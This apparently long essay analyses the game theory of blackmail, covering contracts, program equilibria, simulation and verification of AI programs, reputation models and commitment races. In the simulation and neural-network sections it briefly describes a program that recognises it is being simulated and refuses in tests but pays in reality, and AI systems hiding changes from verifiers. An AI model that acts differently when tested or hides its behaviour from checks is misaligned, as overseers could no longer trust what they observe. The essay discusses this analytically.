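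A contract against paying blackmail is harder to make binding. Suppose the mayor agrees to give a business partner 95 if he ever pays a blackmailer. Paying would then cost him 105, so he should refuse and lose 100. But the partner gets nothing if the mayor refuses, so once the threat has arrived, the mayor can offer the partner 40 to cancel the contract and then pay the boss 10. The mayor loses 50 instead of 100, and the partner gains 40. A boss who foresees this will ignore the contract.

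A law against paying avoids this problem if officials can't sell exemptions. Blackmailers can also learn about a law without studying each victim. But the authorities have to find out about the payment, which both parties want to hide. Given the mayor's payoffs, he will refuse only if the expected penalty exceeds 90. If the authorities discover only one payment in ten, the fine must exceed 900. The boss can read the law, but to know whether it will stop the mayor, she also has to estimate his chance of getting caught.

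### Reading the victim's code

If the victim is a computer program, a blackmailer might be able to read the policy itself. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Tennenholtz's solution, both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces defection, and so does worse. The two programs are therefore a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

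The same idea works in other games. Tennenholtz calculates the lowest payoff that the other players can force on each player. He proves that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives every player at least that much. The programs sustain the outcome by detecting deviations and punishing the player responsible.

This result is less encouraging for a blackmail victim than it sounds. The mayor can hold the boss to 0 by refusing, and she can hold him to −10 by threatening him. She gets at least 0 and he gets at least −10 whether she leaves him alone, threatens him and is paid, or blackmails him half the time. If each can read the other's program, his refusal is credible, but so is a program of hers that threatens him whatever he does. Mutual transparency therefore doesn't settle which of them gets their way.

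Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because it checks for identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, both programs defect. Later researchers designed programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Two copies cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

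A blackmailer could use a similar program, but she would have to decide what it should do when it finds no proof. If it threatens unless it can prove that the victim would refuse, it will threaten refusers whose code is too tangled to analyse. If it threatens only when it can prove that the victim would pay, it will spare even payers with such code. The crime boss would probably choose the first rule, because a 5 per cent chance of payment is enough for her. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, who needs to be 99.9 per cent sure of payment, would choose the second, so tangled code would protect victims from her but not from the boss.

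Duclaux and colleagues also consider players with only partial information about each other. One player might be able to query an AI model without seeing inside it, or might know only which family of models it belongs to. In their framework, each program receives probabilities for what the other program might be. If these always identify the other program exactly, the framework reduces to the ordinary theory of programs that read each other's code, and if they reveal nothing, it reduces to the original game. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

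Those experiments concern a game in which both players gain from cooperating, so they don't show that transparency reduces blackmail. But the framework does show that a victim needs to reveal information that distinguishes it from other members of its model family. If the boss knows only the family, she has to treat all its members alike. She leaves them alone if fewer than 1 in 21 would pay, and otherwise threatens them all, including those that would refuse.

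### Running a copy

A blackmailer who can't understand a program may still be able to run it, give it a threat and watch what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recommends simulation for programs that are hard to interpret. But two programs that each begin by simulating the other may never finish. The paper describes programs that avoid this by cooperating immediately with a small probability and simulating the other the rest of the time. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without starting another, and the process ends.

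The boss doesn't face this difficulty if the mayor's program refuses everyone, because that program doesn't need to examine the boss's. Fiona's policy would be harder to check. As an FDT agent, she refuses only if the false alarm rate is low enough, so a copy of her would have to work out how accurate the blackmailer is, perhaps by simulating the blackmailer in turn.

The ability to simulate a victim can hurt a blackmailer. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with their Commitment Game, in which one player has an option that is better for her whatever the other player does. If he can't simulate her, he expects her to take it, and his best reply gives him a payoff of 2 and her 1. If he can simulate her, she may choose her other option, and his best reply then gives him 1 and her 2. When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone pays him to simulate her, he always does,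 and only the outcome that is worse for him remains an equilibrium.

The crime boss is in a similar position. She gets 20 if she never looks, because the mayor then plans to pay, but 0 if she always looks, because he can make sure that she finds a refuser. Looking would save her money if the victims' policies were fixed, but it costs her money if they choose their policies knowing that she will look. She would therefore like them to believe that she can't look. This reasoning holds only if she always responds in the most profitable way to what she finds, as Kovařík and colleagues assume, so it doesn't cover a boss who would threaten a known refuser anyway.

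Being open to simulation can also harm the victim. In another of their examples, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money, so she refuses to join the business and both lose out. Similarly, a blackmail victim that hands over a complete copy of itself may reveal more secrets, or the largest sum it would pay.

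Kovařík and colleagues list several ways simulation can mislead an adversary. The victim might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. The copy might also recognize that it is in a simulation. A dishonest victim could exploit this with a program that refuses in every simulation but pays in reality.

Randomness causes a different problem. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals even the results of the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies what happens when the simulator can't foresee them. Suppose a victim's program pays one time in ten, which is enough to make a threat worthwhile for the boss. If she runs the program only once, she will probably see it refuse.

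The two sides could agree to run a simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that if AI players can jointly simulate their situation, and the simulated players can do the same, the game becomes equivalent to a repeated version of itself. But according to the paper, players are likely to use such a system only if they all hope to gain from it. In the mayor's game, every outcome that the boss prefers to making no threat is worse for the mayor than no threat, so the two are unlikely to agree to a joint simulation.

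### Checking a neural network

Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced AI systems reading each other's code. Leskelä doubts that this will be easy, because current methods produce systems that may be as opaque as human brains and much less similar to one another. Advanced systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to understand. But a system could still hide a change it made to its surroundings before the redesign, much as the mayor could leave money with his sister.

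Leskelä suggests that AI systems might instead build a much more powerful arbitrator to check whether commitments are sincere. If several of them built it together, none could easily bias it. But it would be expensive to run, and a refuser would probably have to pay most of the cost. The mayor, for example, would pay up to 10 to escape a certain threat, while information about his policy is worth less than 1 to the boss.

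A less demanding method relies on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. This would deter the boss only if she trusted the person vouching for the mayor. She could not rely on his friends, since they would vouch for him even if he planned to pay.

Leskelä also argues that threats are harder to verify than cooperative agreements. Verification often takes some effort from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Refusals have a similar problem, because a blackmailer may prefer not to learn the target's policy. A flat refusal is at least simple enough for a crude device to carry out, whereas Leskelä thinks such devices can't represent most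 complicated agreements.

Commenters on Leskelä's post disagreed with its pessimism about neural networks. One suggested that two AI systems could exchange copies and test them in invented situations, such as a chance to betray a partner, without needing to understand how each other worked. Another thought that examining a network might well be easier than hiding its intentions. This commenter had once considered such checks useless because a system could modify itself or hand over to a successor, but now thought that checking a network's behavior could be enough if the agent had bound itself to use that network.

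Leskelä pointed out that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers mostly don't understand even a worm with 302 neurons. The second commenter replied that researchers may know how the worm's neurons connect without knowing the strengths of the connections, so they can't run its brain as they could run a neural network. This is a good reply to the analogy, because the boss can test a network by running it, without understanding it. If she starts by treating every rate of payment as equally likely, 20 refusals in a row reduce her estimate of the chance of payment to 1 in 22, just below her threshold. But the tests are useful only if the network can't distinguish them from a real threat, and if the same network will make the real decision.

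The second commenter suggested meeting the latter condition with a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. A blockchain can hold smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect each other, as Tennenholtz's programs do. The mayor could put his savings into a smart contract that sends money only to a published list of recipients, and the boss could read its code.

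*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes several weaknesses of such systems. The operators who decide the order of transactions can see other people's plans and insert their own transactions first. An operator working with the boss might delay the mayor's commitment until the boss had made her threat. A contract may also act on false information. If the mayor's list includes a consultant who is secretly working for the boss, the contract will pay the consultant without recording the payment as a ransom.

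It is also hard to prove that an AI system is running the network it is said to run. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic proofs were possible for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. A trusted intermediary could vouch for the network instead, but the victim could bribe it to lie. The remaining option is to monitor the system and penalize cheating, which fails if cheating once is worth more than the penalty. The mayor, for example, gains 90 by secretly paying instead of refusing. Even with proof of which network is running, its owner may be willing to pay from another account.

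## Refusing in order to build a reputation

A blackmailer who can't read a victim's character, contracts or code can still find out how the victim responded to the last threat. If the mayor refused one crime boss and put up with the scandal, the next may read about it in a newspaper and expect him to refuse again.

Carl, who follows CDT, pays in Mechanical Blackmail because he can't affect a prediction the blackmailer has already made. But if more demands may follow, refusing now can reduce later threats, and under CDT he should weigh that effect like any other. He may then refuse even without a hypnotist, pride or a different decision theory.

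### How many demands a refusal has to prevent

Suppose the mayor faces one demand per period, and a loss in the next period counts *f* times as much as the same loss today. A low *f* can mean that he is impatient or that further demands are unlikely. If he always pays, his losses are *d* + *fd* + *f*²*d* and so on, which add up to *d*/(1 − *f*). If a single refusal would end all future demands, he loses *D* once. Refusing is then better when

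*D* < *d*/(1 − *f*).

In other words, *f* must exceed 1 − *d*/*D*. This threshold is 0.9 for the crime boss's demand and 0.999 for a demand of $1,000 backed by $1,000,000 of harm. A perfectly patient victim would have to expect more than ten demands in the first case and more than a thousand in the second, counting the present one. Gauthier's test for policies used similar arithmetic, but under it the mayor could count demands that his policy had already prevented, whereas Carl counts only those still to come.

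Reputation is therefore a poor defense against large, rare harms. If the mayor discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, *f* is 0.95 when demands come yearly but only about 0.6 when they come once a decade. At 0.6, he should refuse a demand for 10 only if the threatened harm is below 25.

The threatened harm may also end the series of demands. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives the example of a central bank that a successful currency attack could topple. A player may be unable to build a reputation at all if the game is likely to end before opponents learn to expect toughness. Likewise, a mayor whom the scandal would force out of office has few later demands to deter.

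Some blackmailers will also ignore his record. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) studies a company that fights new competitors at a loss to discourage others, and allows for competitors who enter even when a fight is certain. Applying its analysis to blackmail replaces *f* in the condition with *f*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of indiscriminate blackmailers. If *t* is 5 per cent, the mayor needs an *f* of about 0.95 instead of 0.9. If *t* is above 10 per cent, no amount of patience is enough. Ten per cent is also the largest share of indiscriminate blackmailers he could tolerate if the others predicted him perfectly.

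A refusal can sometimes end demands without creating a reputation. Once the mayor's secret has been published, nobody can demand money to keep it quiet, whereas the boss can demand more from a mayor who paid. But a gang that burns down a shop can threaten the shopkeeper again after he rebuilds.

### The chain-store paradox

The condition assumes that later blackmailers will treat one refusal as a sign that the target will refuse again. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) describes a game in which fully rational opponents would not draw that conclusion. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each, one after another, and each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns. In each town, the store is in the position of Rasmusen's monopolist, who would rather share the market than start a price war. Intuitively, the store should fight the first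 few entrants to frighten off the rest.

Now suppose the mayor knows that he will face exactly 20 blackmailers before he retires, and they know it too. Refusing the first would cost him 90 more than paying, but would save him 190 if it stopped the other 19. At the twentieth demand, though, he has no later blackmailers to deter, so he pays. Everyone knows this at the nineteenth demand, so refusing that one would gain him nothing, and he pays it too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth demand, and so on back to the first. He pays all 20 and loses 200.

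Milgrom and Roberts point out that, by this reasoning, even if the chain store had fought every previous entrant, the next competitor would still expect it to share the market. Selten called the conclusion a paradox because he found it at odds with how people would plausibly behave, and he thought that explaining their behavior would take a theory of limited rationality.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should instead treat such a game as an individual decision problem and assign probabilities to what the others will do. A mayor who thinks blackmailers predict his behavior from his record would then refuse the early demands. CDT allows this because it requires Carl to consider the effects of his acts but doesn't require him to assume that everyone else reasons backwards from the last demand.

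The unravelling also depends on a known last demand. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series has no fixed end, fighting every challenge can be an equilibrium whenever a condition equivalent to *D* < *d*/(1 − *f*) holds. But giving in every time is also an equilibrium, and so are some odd patterns, such as a sufficiently patient mayor paying every hundredth blackmailer and refusing all the others.

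### When blackmailers have a small doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the known last round but has the competitors believe there is a small chance that the monopolist is "strong" and prefers fighting to sharing. Otherwise he is "weak" and prefers sharing, but he can imitate a strong monopolist by fighting. In blackmail, the strong type could be a mayor who is too proud to pay or has secretly been hypnotized to refuse.

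In their units, a weak monopolist gets *a* if a competitor stays out, 0 if he shares and −1 if he fights. The competitor gets 0 by staying out, *b* if he shares and *b* − 1 if he fights. Kreps and Wilson assume that *a* is above 1 and that *b* is between 0 and 1. They number the competitors backwards, so that competitor 1 is the last, and write *p*ₙ for the probability that competitor *n* gives to the monopolist being strong. Competitor *n* then stays out if

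*p*ₙ > *b*ⁿ

and enters if *p*ₙ is below *b*ⁿ. At exact equality she stays out with probability 1/*a*.

Because *bⁿ* shrinks rapidly as *n* grows, even a small chance that the monopolist is strong deters competitors while many rounds remain. If *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to deter them with ten rounds left. If the chance is one in ten, nobody enters until the last three rounds. If a competitor enters with three rounds left, a weak monopolist fights with probability one third. If he fights, the next competitor raises her estimate that he is strong from 10 to 25 per cent. If he gives in, she knows he is weak, and everyone enters from then on.

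The assumption that *a* is above 1 means that deterring one challenge is worth more than it costs to fight one. In blackmail, deterring a demand saves *d*, while refusing one costs an extra *D* − *d*, so *a* is *d*/(*D* − *d*). The assumption holds only if the threatened harm is less than twice the demand. It holds in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the trading agent can pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, but it fails badly in the other two cases:

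| Case | *a* | *b* = *g*/(*g* + *c*) | Most threats a steady refuser would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime boss | 1/9 | 20/21 | 94 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 1/999 | 1/1,001 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |

Kreps and Wilson's exact rule can't apply to the mayor, since 1/*a* would be 9, which isn't a probability. Near the end of the series, a weak player must be willing to randomize between fighting and giving in, so the chance of deterring the next challenger has to make up for the loss from fighting. Even if refusing were certain to deter one blackmailer, that would make up for only a ninth of what the mayor loses by refusing. Kreps and Wilson say that when *a* is below 1, there are still no challenges while enough rounds remain, but play near the end becomes more complicated.

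They also consider a monopolist who discounts the future, and he gives in to the first challenge if his discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1). In the blackmail notation, 1/(*a* + 1) equals 1 − *d*/*D*, so the mayor again needs an *f* above 0.9. Doubt about his character can make his refusals persuasive, but refusing still isn't worthwhile if he expects too few demands.

The last column of the table assumes that blackmailers initially see a 1 per cent chance that the victim always refuses. A blackmailer makes a threat only if she thinks the chance of refusal is at most *b*. Each refusal then multiplies the believed chance that the victim always refuses by at least 1/*b*, which limits how many threats the victim can face. Milgrom and Roberts derive a limit of the same form, which doesn't depend on the number of challengers. The crime boss loses so little from a refusal that each one barely changes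 what her successors should do. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail needs to be 99.9 per cent sure of payment, so a 1 per cent chance of refusal stops her from making even one threat.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) turn this kind of limit into a general guarantee for one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived opponents. His "Stackelberg strategy" is the pure strategy he would most like to commit to, which for the mayor is refusal. If opponents give any positive probability to his always playing it, his payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from a real commitment as his discount factor approaches 1. Manea explains in the lecture slides *Reputation* that if opponents ruled out such a commitment, a patient player's payoff could fall anywhere in a wide range.

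The guarantee is weak unless the mayor is extremely patient. In the worst case, he suffers all 94 threats at the start, and his average loss per period is 100 × (1 − *f*⁹⁴). That is about 61 when *f* is 0.99, 9 when it is 0.999 and 0.9 when it is 0.9999. Paying every time costs him 10 per period, so *f* must be about 0.999 or more for the guarantee to be better than paying. He may do much better than the guarantee.

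Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. This problem arises in blackmail, since opponents can't observe whether a mayor who has never been threatened would pay or refuse. It does him little harm, though, because his policy stays hidden only when nobody threatens him.

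Milgrom and Roberts introduce doubt in a different way. Their company always loses by fighting, but its competitors suspect that it may be following a simple rule of fighting everyone. Milgrom and Roberts also show that a blackmailer may leave the mayor alone even if she knows for certain that he would rather pay. The mayor only has to be unsure what later blackmailers know about him. He would then refuse her in order to keep the later ones guessing, and she can foresee that.

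All these results depend on what the initial doubt is about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they admit that game theory offers no way to decide which uncertainty to choose. A mayor therefore can't infer from their model that blackmailers suspect him of being strong, and the blackmailers may know too little about him to suspect anything so specific.

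### One blackmailer who keeps coming back

In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, whether the monopolist meets many competitors or the same one repeatedly makes little difference. It matters more if the monopolist and a repeat competitor are each unsure about the other. Suppose an employee thinks his boss might gain from threatening him even when he refuses. A boss who doesn't gain from refused threats may then keep making them, hoping he will mistake her for one who does. Each tries to outlast the other, and Kreps and Wilson compare the result to the game of chicken.

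They solve a version in which the encounters are very frequent and the stakes in each are small. The mayor has the upper hand only if the probability that he is strong, raised to a certain power, is higher than the probability that the crime boss is strong. With the payoffs of the crime boss example, the power is 180. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she is strong, he has the upper hand only if she is more than 97 per cent sure that he is. The threshold is this high because she risks 1 to gain 20 in each encounter, while he risks an extra 90 to save 10, so she can hold out much longer.

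Blackmailers who each make only one demand have less reason to pretend, since they won't benefit from a reputation of their own. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* similarly finds that when both players are long-lived, reputation generally guarantees a lower payoff than in Levine and Fudenberg's result.

### Chain-store games in the laboratory

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment at Princeton that tested the theory. Each defender faced four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger saw how the defender had responded to earlier ones. A third of the defenders were committed, with payoffs that made fighting profitable. The others earned 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Challengers didn't know which kind they faced. Everyone played the series four times.

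More than 80 per cent of challengers entered in the first round of the shorter game, whereas the theory predicts about 36 per cent in each round as long as the defender hasn't backed down. The rate was similarly high in the longer game, where the theory predicts that nobody will challenge in the first three rounds because even uncommitted defenders will fight. Most uncommitted defenders gave in to their first challenger. They fought more in the middle rounds, and kept fighting later in the series than the theory predicts.

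Reputation still mattered, since challengers were significantly more likely to enter if they had seen the defender back down. Tingley and Walter also ran a single-round version, in which uncommitted defenders fought only 8 per cent of the time, so the fighting in the longer games wasn't simply a taste for revenge. Some defenders never learned to build a reputation, and one advised future players to choose the 160 points every time.

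Results elsewhere are mixed. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) used eight-round games and found that weak monopolists often fought early entrants, even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists. But their results contradicted several of the theory's more detailed predictions. In the dissertation *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, competitors entered in 459 of 550 trials (83 per cent), and attempts to deter them mostly failed.

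Clearer signals may help build a reputation. *The Dominance of Reputation in Continuous Time* (Beck, 2024) reports an experiment in which an incumbent faced five entrants in turn, each of whom needed time to build up capacity. The incumbent had a strong reputation from the first round when he could fight or relent at any moment, but needed about three rounds when he could act only at fixed intervals. Most blackmail is closer to the fixed-interval version, since a victim can usually refuse a given demand only once and can't undo the consequences.

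The mayor has more reason to worry about these results than a chain store does. Tingley and Walter's defenders gave up 90 points by fighting and gained 140 from each challenger they deterred, so deterring one challenger more than made up for a fight. The mayor would have to deter nine blackmailers to make up for one refusal. If blackmailers test him as readily as the students tested each other, he may never recover his losses.

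### What stops a record from deterring

A record of refusing deters blackmailers only if they can see it. Both parties to a payment usually want to hide it, so a mayor who has quietly paid five times looks the same as one whom nobody has threatened. This tempts Carl to refuse in public and pay in private. Suppose *f* is 0.95 and Carl's reputation keeps away all blackmailers except one, who threatens him by mistake. Refusing leaves him 90 worse off now than paying would. If he pays and the news gets out, he expects to lose another 190 to later demands. So he should refuse only if he thinks there is at least a 47 per cent chance that others would learn of the payment.

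Refusals can also go unnoticed, because when a scandal breaks, the public may not know that anyone first offered to suppress it. The mayor can reveal the offer by publishing the boss's letter, but he has no equally simple way to prove that he has never paid.

Blackmailers who don't check the record are as bad for him as indiscriminate ones. In a one-off encounter *f* is zero, so the condition becomes *D* < *d*, which is never true of blackmail.

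Blackmailers may also learn little about the next case from a record. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a company that fights shows only that its cost of fighting is below some level. A mayor who once accepted a loss of 100 hasn't shown that he would accept a loss of 1,000, and blackmailers learn even less about his successor from his refusal. If blackmailers judge all mayors alike, each mayor suffers the whole loss from his refusal while most of the benefit goes to others, so Carl has little reason to refuse on their behalf. A government can look further ahead, and some have records of making or refusing concessions to kidnappers.

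### Reputation compared with prediction

Fiona, who follows FDT, can refuse for Carl's reasons as well as her own, because she also cares about what her acts cause. They differ when a blackmailer can work out their reasoning and isn't just extrapolating from the past. With the mayor's payoffs, they would respond as follows:

| Situation | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| One demand, from an accurate predictor | Pays | Refuses |
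| First of many demands, from blackmailers who go only by the record | Refuses if *f* is above 0.9 | Refuses if *f* is above 0.9 |
| Known last demand, from a blackmailer who goes only by the record | Pays | Pays |
| Twenty demands, from accurate predictors who all know the number | Pays every time | Refuses every time |
| One demand, from someone who neither predicts nor checks the record | Pays | Pays |

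Fiona pays the last blackmailer who goes only by her record because the record is already complete, and what she would do at the last demand cannot affect it. She would pay a blackmailer who chose victims by eye color for the same reason. In the fourth case, the predictors foresee her response to every demand, including the last, so the backward induction cannot start from her paying the last demand.

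Fiona's protection doesn't depend on how many demands she expects, and she doesn't have to suffer a series of losses to establish it. But it works only if blackmailers can predict how she will reason, with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. Carl's protection requires only that they remember his past refusals and expect him to refuse again, which is much easier. People like Fiona may also make his refusals more effective, since a few victims who really would refuse give blackmailers reason to suspect that he is one of them.

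A patient Carl with a reputation to protect can look just like Fiona. A boss who wants to tell them apart could offer to take the money in complete secrecy and never come back. If they believe her, Carl will accept, but Fiona will still refuse if she thinks the boss made the offer because she expected Fiona to accept.

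## Blackmailers who commit first or ignore the refusal

Carl's record and Fiona's reasoning both protect against a blackmailer who makes no threat when she expects a refusal. The crime boss can try to become a blackmailer who makes the threat anyway. Suppose anti-blackmail hypnosis works so well that every new mayor undergoes it on his first day in office. The boss has plenty of material on the next mayor, but he isn't worried. Then, on the evening of his election, she sends him a video of her own visit to a hypnotist, who has compelled her to blackmail him even if he has bound himself to refuse.

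This removes the first row of the payoff table, in which she makes no threat. The mayor now loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so he pays. He also cancels his own appointment with the hypnotist, because hypnosis would only commit him to refusing and losing 100.

If the mayor had no way to bind himself, the boss would get the same 20 without a hypnotist. Her hypnosis helps her only if it stops him from getting hypnotized himself, so the video has to reach him before his session. If he had his session that afternoon, she is stuck making a threat that loses her 1 and him 100. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* sums this up as "Who precommits first wins". Another commenter, FAWS, adds that being first means the other side learns of the commitment before they can make their own.

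### Absolute commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyzes contests of this kind. It defines an absolute commitment as one that a player can't revoke and that may depend on the other players' commitments. Smart contracts make such commitments possible because anyone can read them and nobody can stop them from running.

Their opening example is the letters of last resort. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Retaliation would achieve nothing by then, so an order to retaliate has the same flaw as the mayor's plan to refuse. But an enemy who expects retaliation may decide not to strike.

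Landis and Schwartzbach then change the story so that the prime minister hears that the enemy will know what the letters contain, and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would now bring on an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenseless. If Britain had committed first, it could have announced that it would order no retaliation if the enemy did the same, and would otherwise attack preemptively. The enemy would then have complied.

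The underlying model comes from Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021), which treats a commitment as a cut in the game tree that deletes some of the player's own future moves. The mayor's hypnosis deletes "pay", and the boss's deletes "make no threat". If both make their cuts, the only path left is the one in which she threatens and he refuses. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player can always choose a commitment that rules nothing out.

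For two players who can see each other's moves, they give a fast algorithm for finding what the first to commit (the leader) can achieve against the other (the follower). It works backwards from the end of the game. At each point it lists the outcomes that the leader could bring about from there:

- Where the follower chooses, an outcome stays on the list only if the other branch's list contains something the follower likes less. The leader can use that as a threat.
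- Where the leader chooses, everything on both branches' lists stays. The leader can also add any later outcome that the follower prefers to something already listed.

When the algorithm reaches the start of the game, the leader picks its favorite outcome from the list.

If the boss commits first, we can list the outcomes she can bring about by working back from the last choice, which is the mayor's. Payment stays on the list because he prefers it (−10) to a refused threat (−100). The refused threat drops off because paying leads to nothing worse for him that she could use to push him into refusing. The first choice is the boss's own, so she keeps payment and adds "no threat". She can't bring the refused threat back, since the mayor prefers both listed outcomes to it. She picks payment and gets 20.

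If the mayor leads instead, the last choice is his own, so payment and the refused threat both stay. At the boss's choice, payment stays because she prefers it to making no threat. A refused threat is worse for her than making no threat (−1 against 0), so "no threat" stays and the refused threat drops off. The list is again "no threat" and "payment". The mayor picks "no threat" and loses nothing.

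So whoever commits first chooses between the same two outcomes and gets their best result in the table. The blackmailer only needs to commit to threatening, or the target to refusing. Neither needs a commitment that depends on the other's.

The algorithm uses only the order of each player's preferences, so a boss who would lose a million from a refused threat wins by committing first just as easily as one who would lose 1. The size of the loss would matter if players were unsure of each other's commitments, but the model assumes they are certain.

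### Games that commitments leave unchanged

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players commit, in any order, doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs. The mayor's game is not Stackelberg resilient, because he pays if nobody commits but receives no threat if he commits first.

The game would pass if the boss demanded more than the mayor would lose from exposure. If he would lose only 5 and she demanded 10, he would refuse without any hypnosis, so she would make no threat, and the algorithm would give the same result whoever leads. According to Landis and Schwartzbach, an attack by commitment needs a threat that the attacker can carry out and an outcome that the attacker prefers to the usual one. Here the boss has no threat bad enough to make the mayor pay.

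Their test cases are two smart contracts that hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In the first, the seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery of the right one. The buyer gives in and loses a deposit. The second contract does the same job but is resilient, because it sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forced a false dispute might lose money if the judge erred, and in any case the threat is no longer severe enough to make the buyer give in.

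Third parties can also interfere with a threat if they commit early enough. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the countess's brother, an archduke, could threaten to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. Landis and Schwartzbach analyze a three-player game in which one player can cancel a threat between the other two by committing before them, but not by committing last. Committing last amounts to making an ordinary move, so everyone expects that player to do whatever suits him at the time. If a police chief would rather not prosecute the boss, his promise to do so protects the mayor only if he commits to it before she makes her own commitment.

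### Commitment races

Landis and Schwartzbach assign the players an order. Without a set order, each player has a reason to commit first, a situation called a commitment race. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

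A player who waits to learn more about the other side may find that it has already committed, and then the best response is to give in. So each side is tempted to commit early, before it has learned or thought much. But the advantage depends on the order in which the two sides learn about each other, so a commitment made a year ago gives no advantage over someone who hasn't heard of it.

With the mayor's figures, both sides can sensibly commit and both lose. If he goes to the hypnotist without checking his messages, he loses 100 if the boss has already bound herself and nothing if she hasn't. If he doesn't go, he loses 10, so he should go if he thinks the chance that she is bound is below 10 per cent, the same limit as for indiscriminate blackmailers. The boss gains on average by binding herself if she thinks the chance that her video will reach him in time is above 1 in 21. If he puts the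 first chance at 5 per cent and she puts the second at 10 per cent, both visit the hypnotist. Unless he sees the video first, he loses 100 and she loses 1.

The mayor could also avoid finding out by opening no messages until after his hypnosis. If the boss knows this, her video can't influence him, and she would gain nothing and lose 1 by binding herself. But she might then start sending videos to candidates long before the election, and they might stop opening their mail even earlier.

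A race to commit first can end badly even if nobody wants to exploit anyone. Suppose two partners have 100 to divide, and each resolves irrevocably to fight anyone who offers less than a fair share. If each honestly believes that a fair share for their own work is 60, they are bound to fight. Each committed as a defense against bullying, before asking what the other would count as bullying.

People can rarely bind themselves at will, which limits the damage, but a program that can rewrite its own code may be able to. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that commitment races might push early, very capable AI systems to adopt fixed policies before they are aware of possibilities that matter to the decision.

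### Whether updateless agents escape the race

An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry to commit, because it acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance. When an updateless mayor opens the boss's video, he considers how he would have wanted to treat bosses who bind themselves. If he refuses them too, a boss who can predict this gains nothing by visiting a hypnotist, so she doesn't go and he never gets the video.

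Several commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* defend this view. One recommends that anyone who wishes they had committed earlier should act as if they had, and calls this a kind of free precommitment. Another denies that an agent can commit first, because its strategy is a fixed fact that others can only discover earlier or later. Yudkowsky, whose model of blackmail the post presents, replies that the countess can decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He thinks the most likely solution is for agents to respond to offers and not to threats.

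The boss can be updateless too. She can act as if she had long ago bound herself to threaten everyone, including mayors who act as if they had long ago bound themselves to refuse. Each chooses the policy that looks best given their initial beliefs. Suppose the mayor initially believes that 5 per cent of bosses would threaten him whatever he did, and that the rest would give up if he refused even those who bind themselves. He expects to lose 5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so he refuses. The boss initially believes that 10 per cent of mayors would pay someone who has bound herself. She expects to gain 1.1 on average by binding herself (a tenth of 20, minus nine tenths of 1), so she does it. Both have chosen correctly given their beliefs, but when they meet, he loses 100 and she loses 1.

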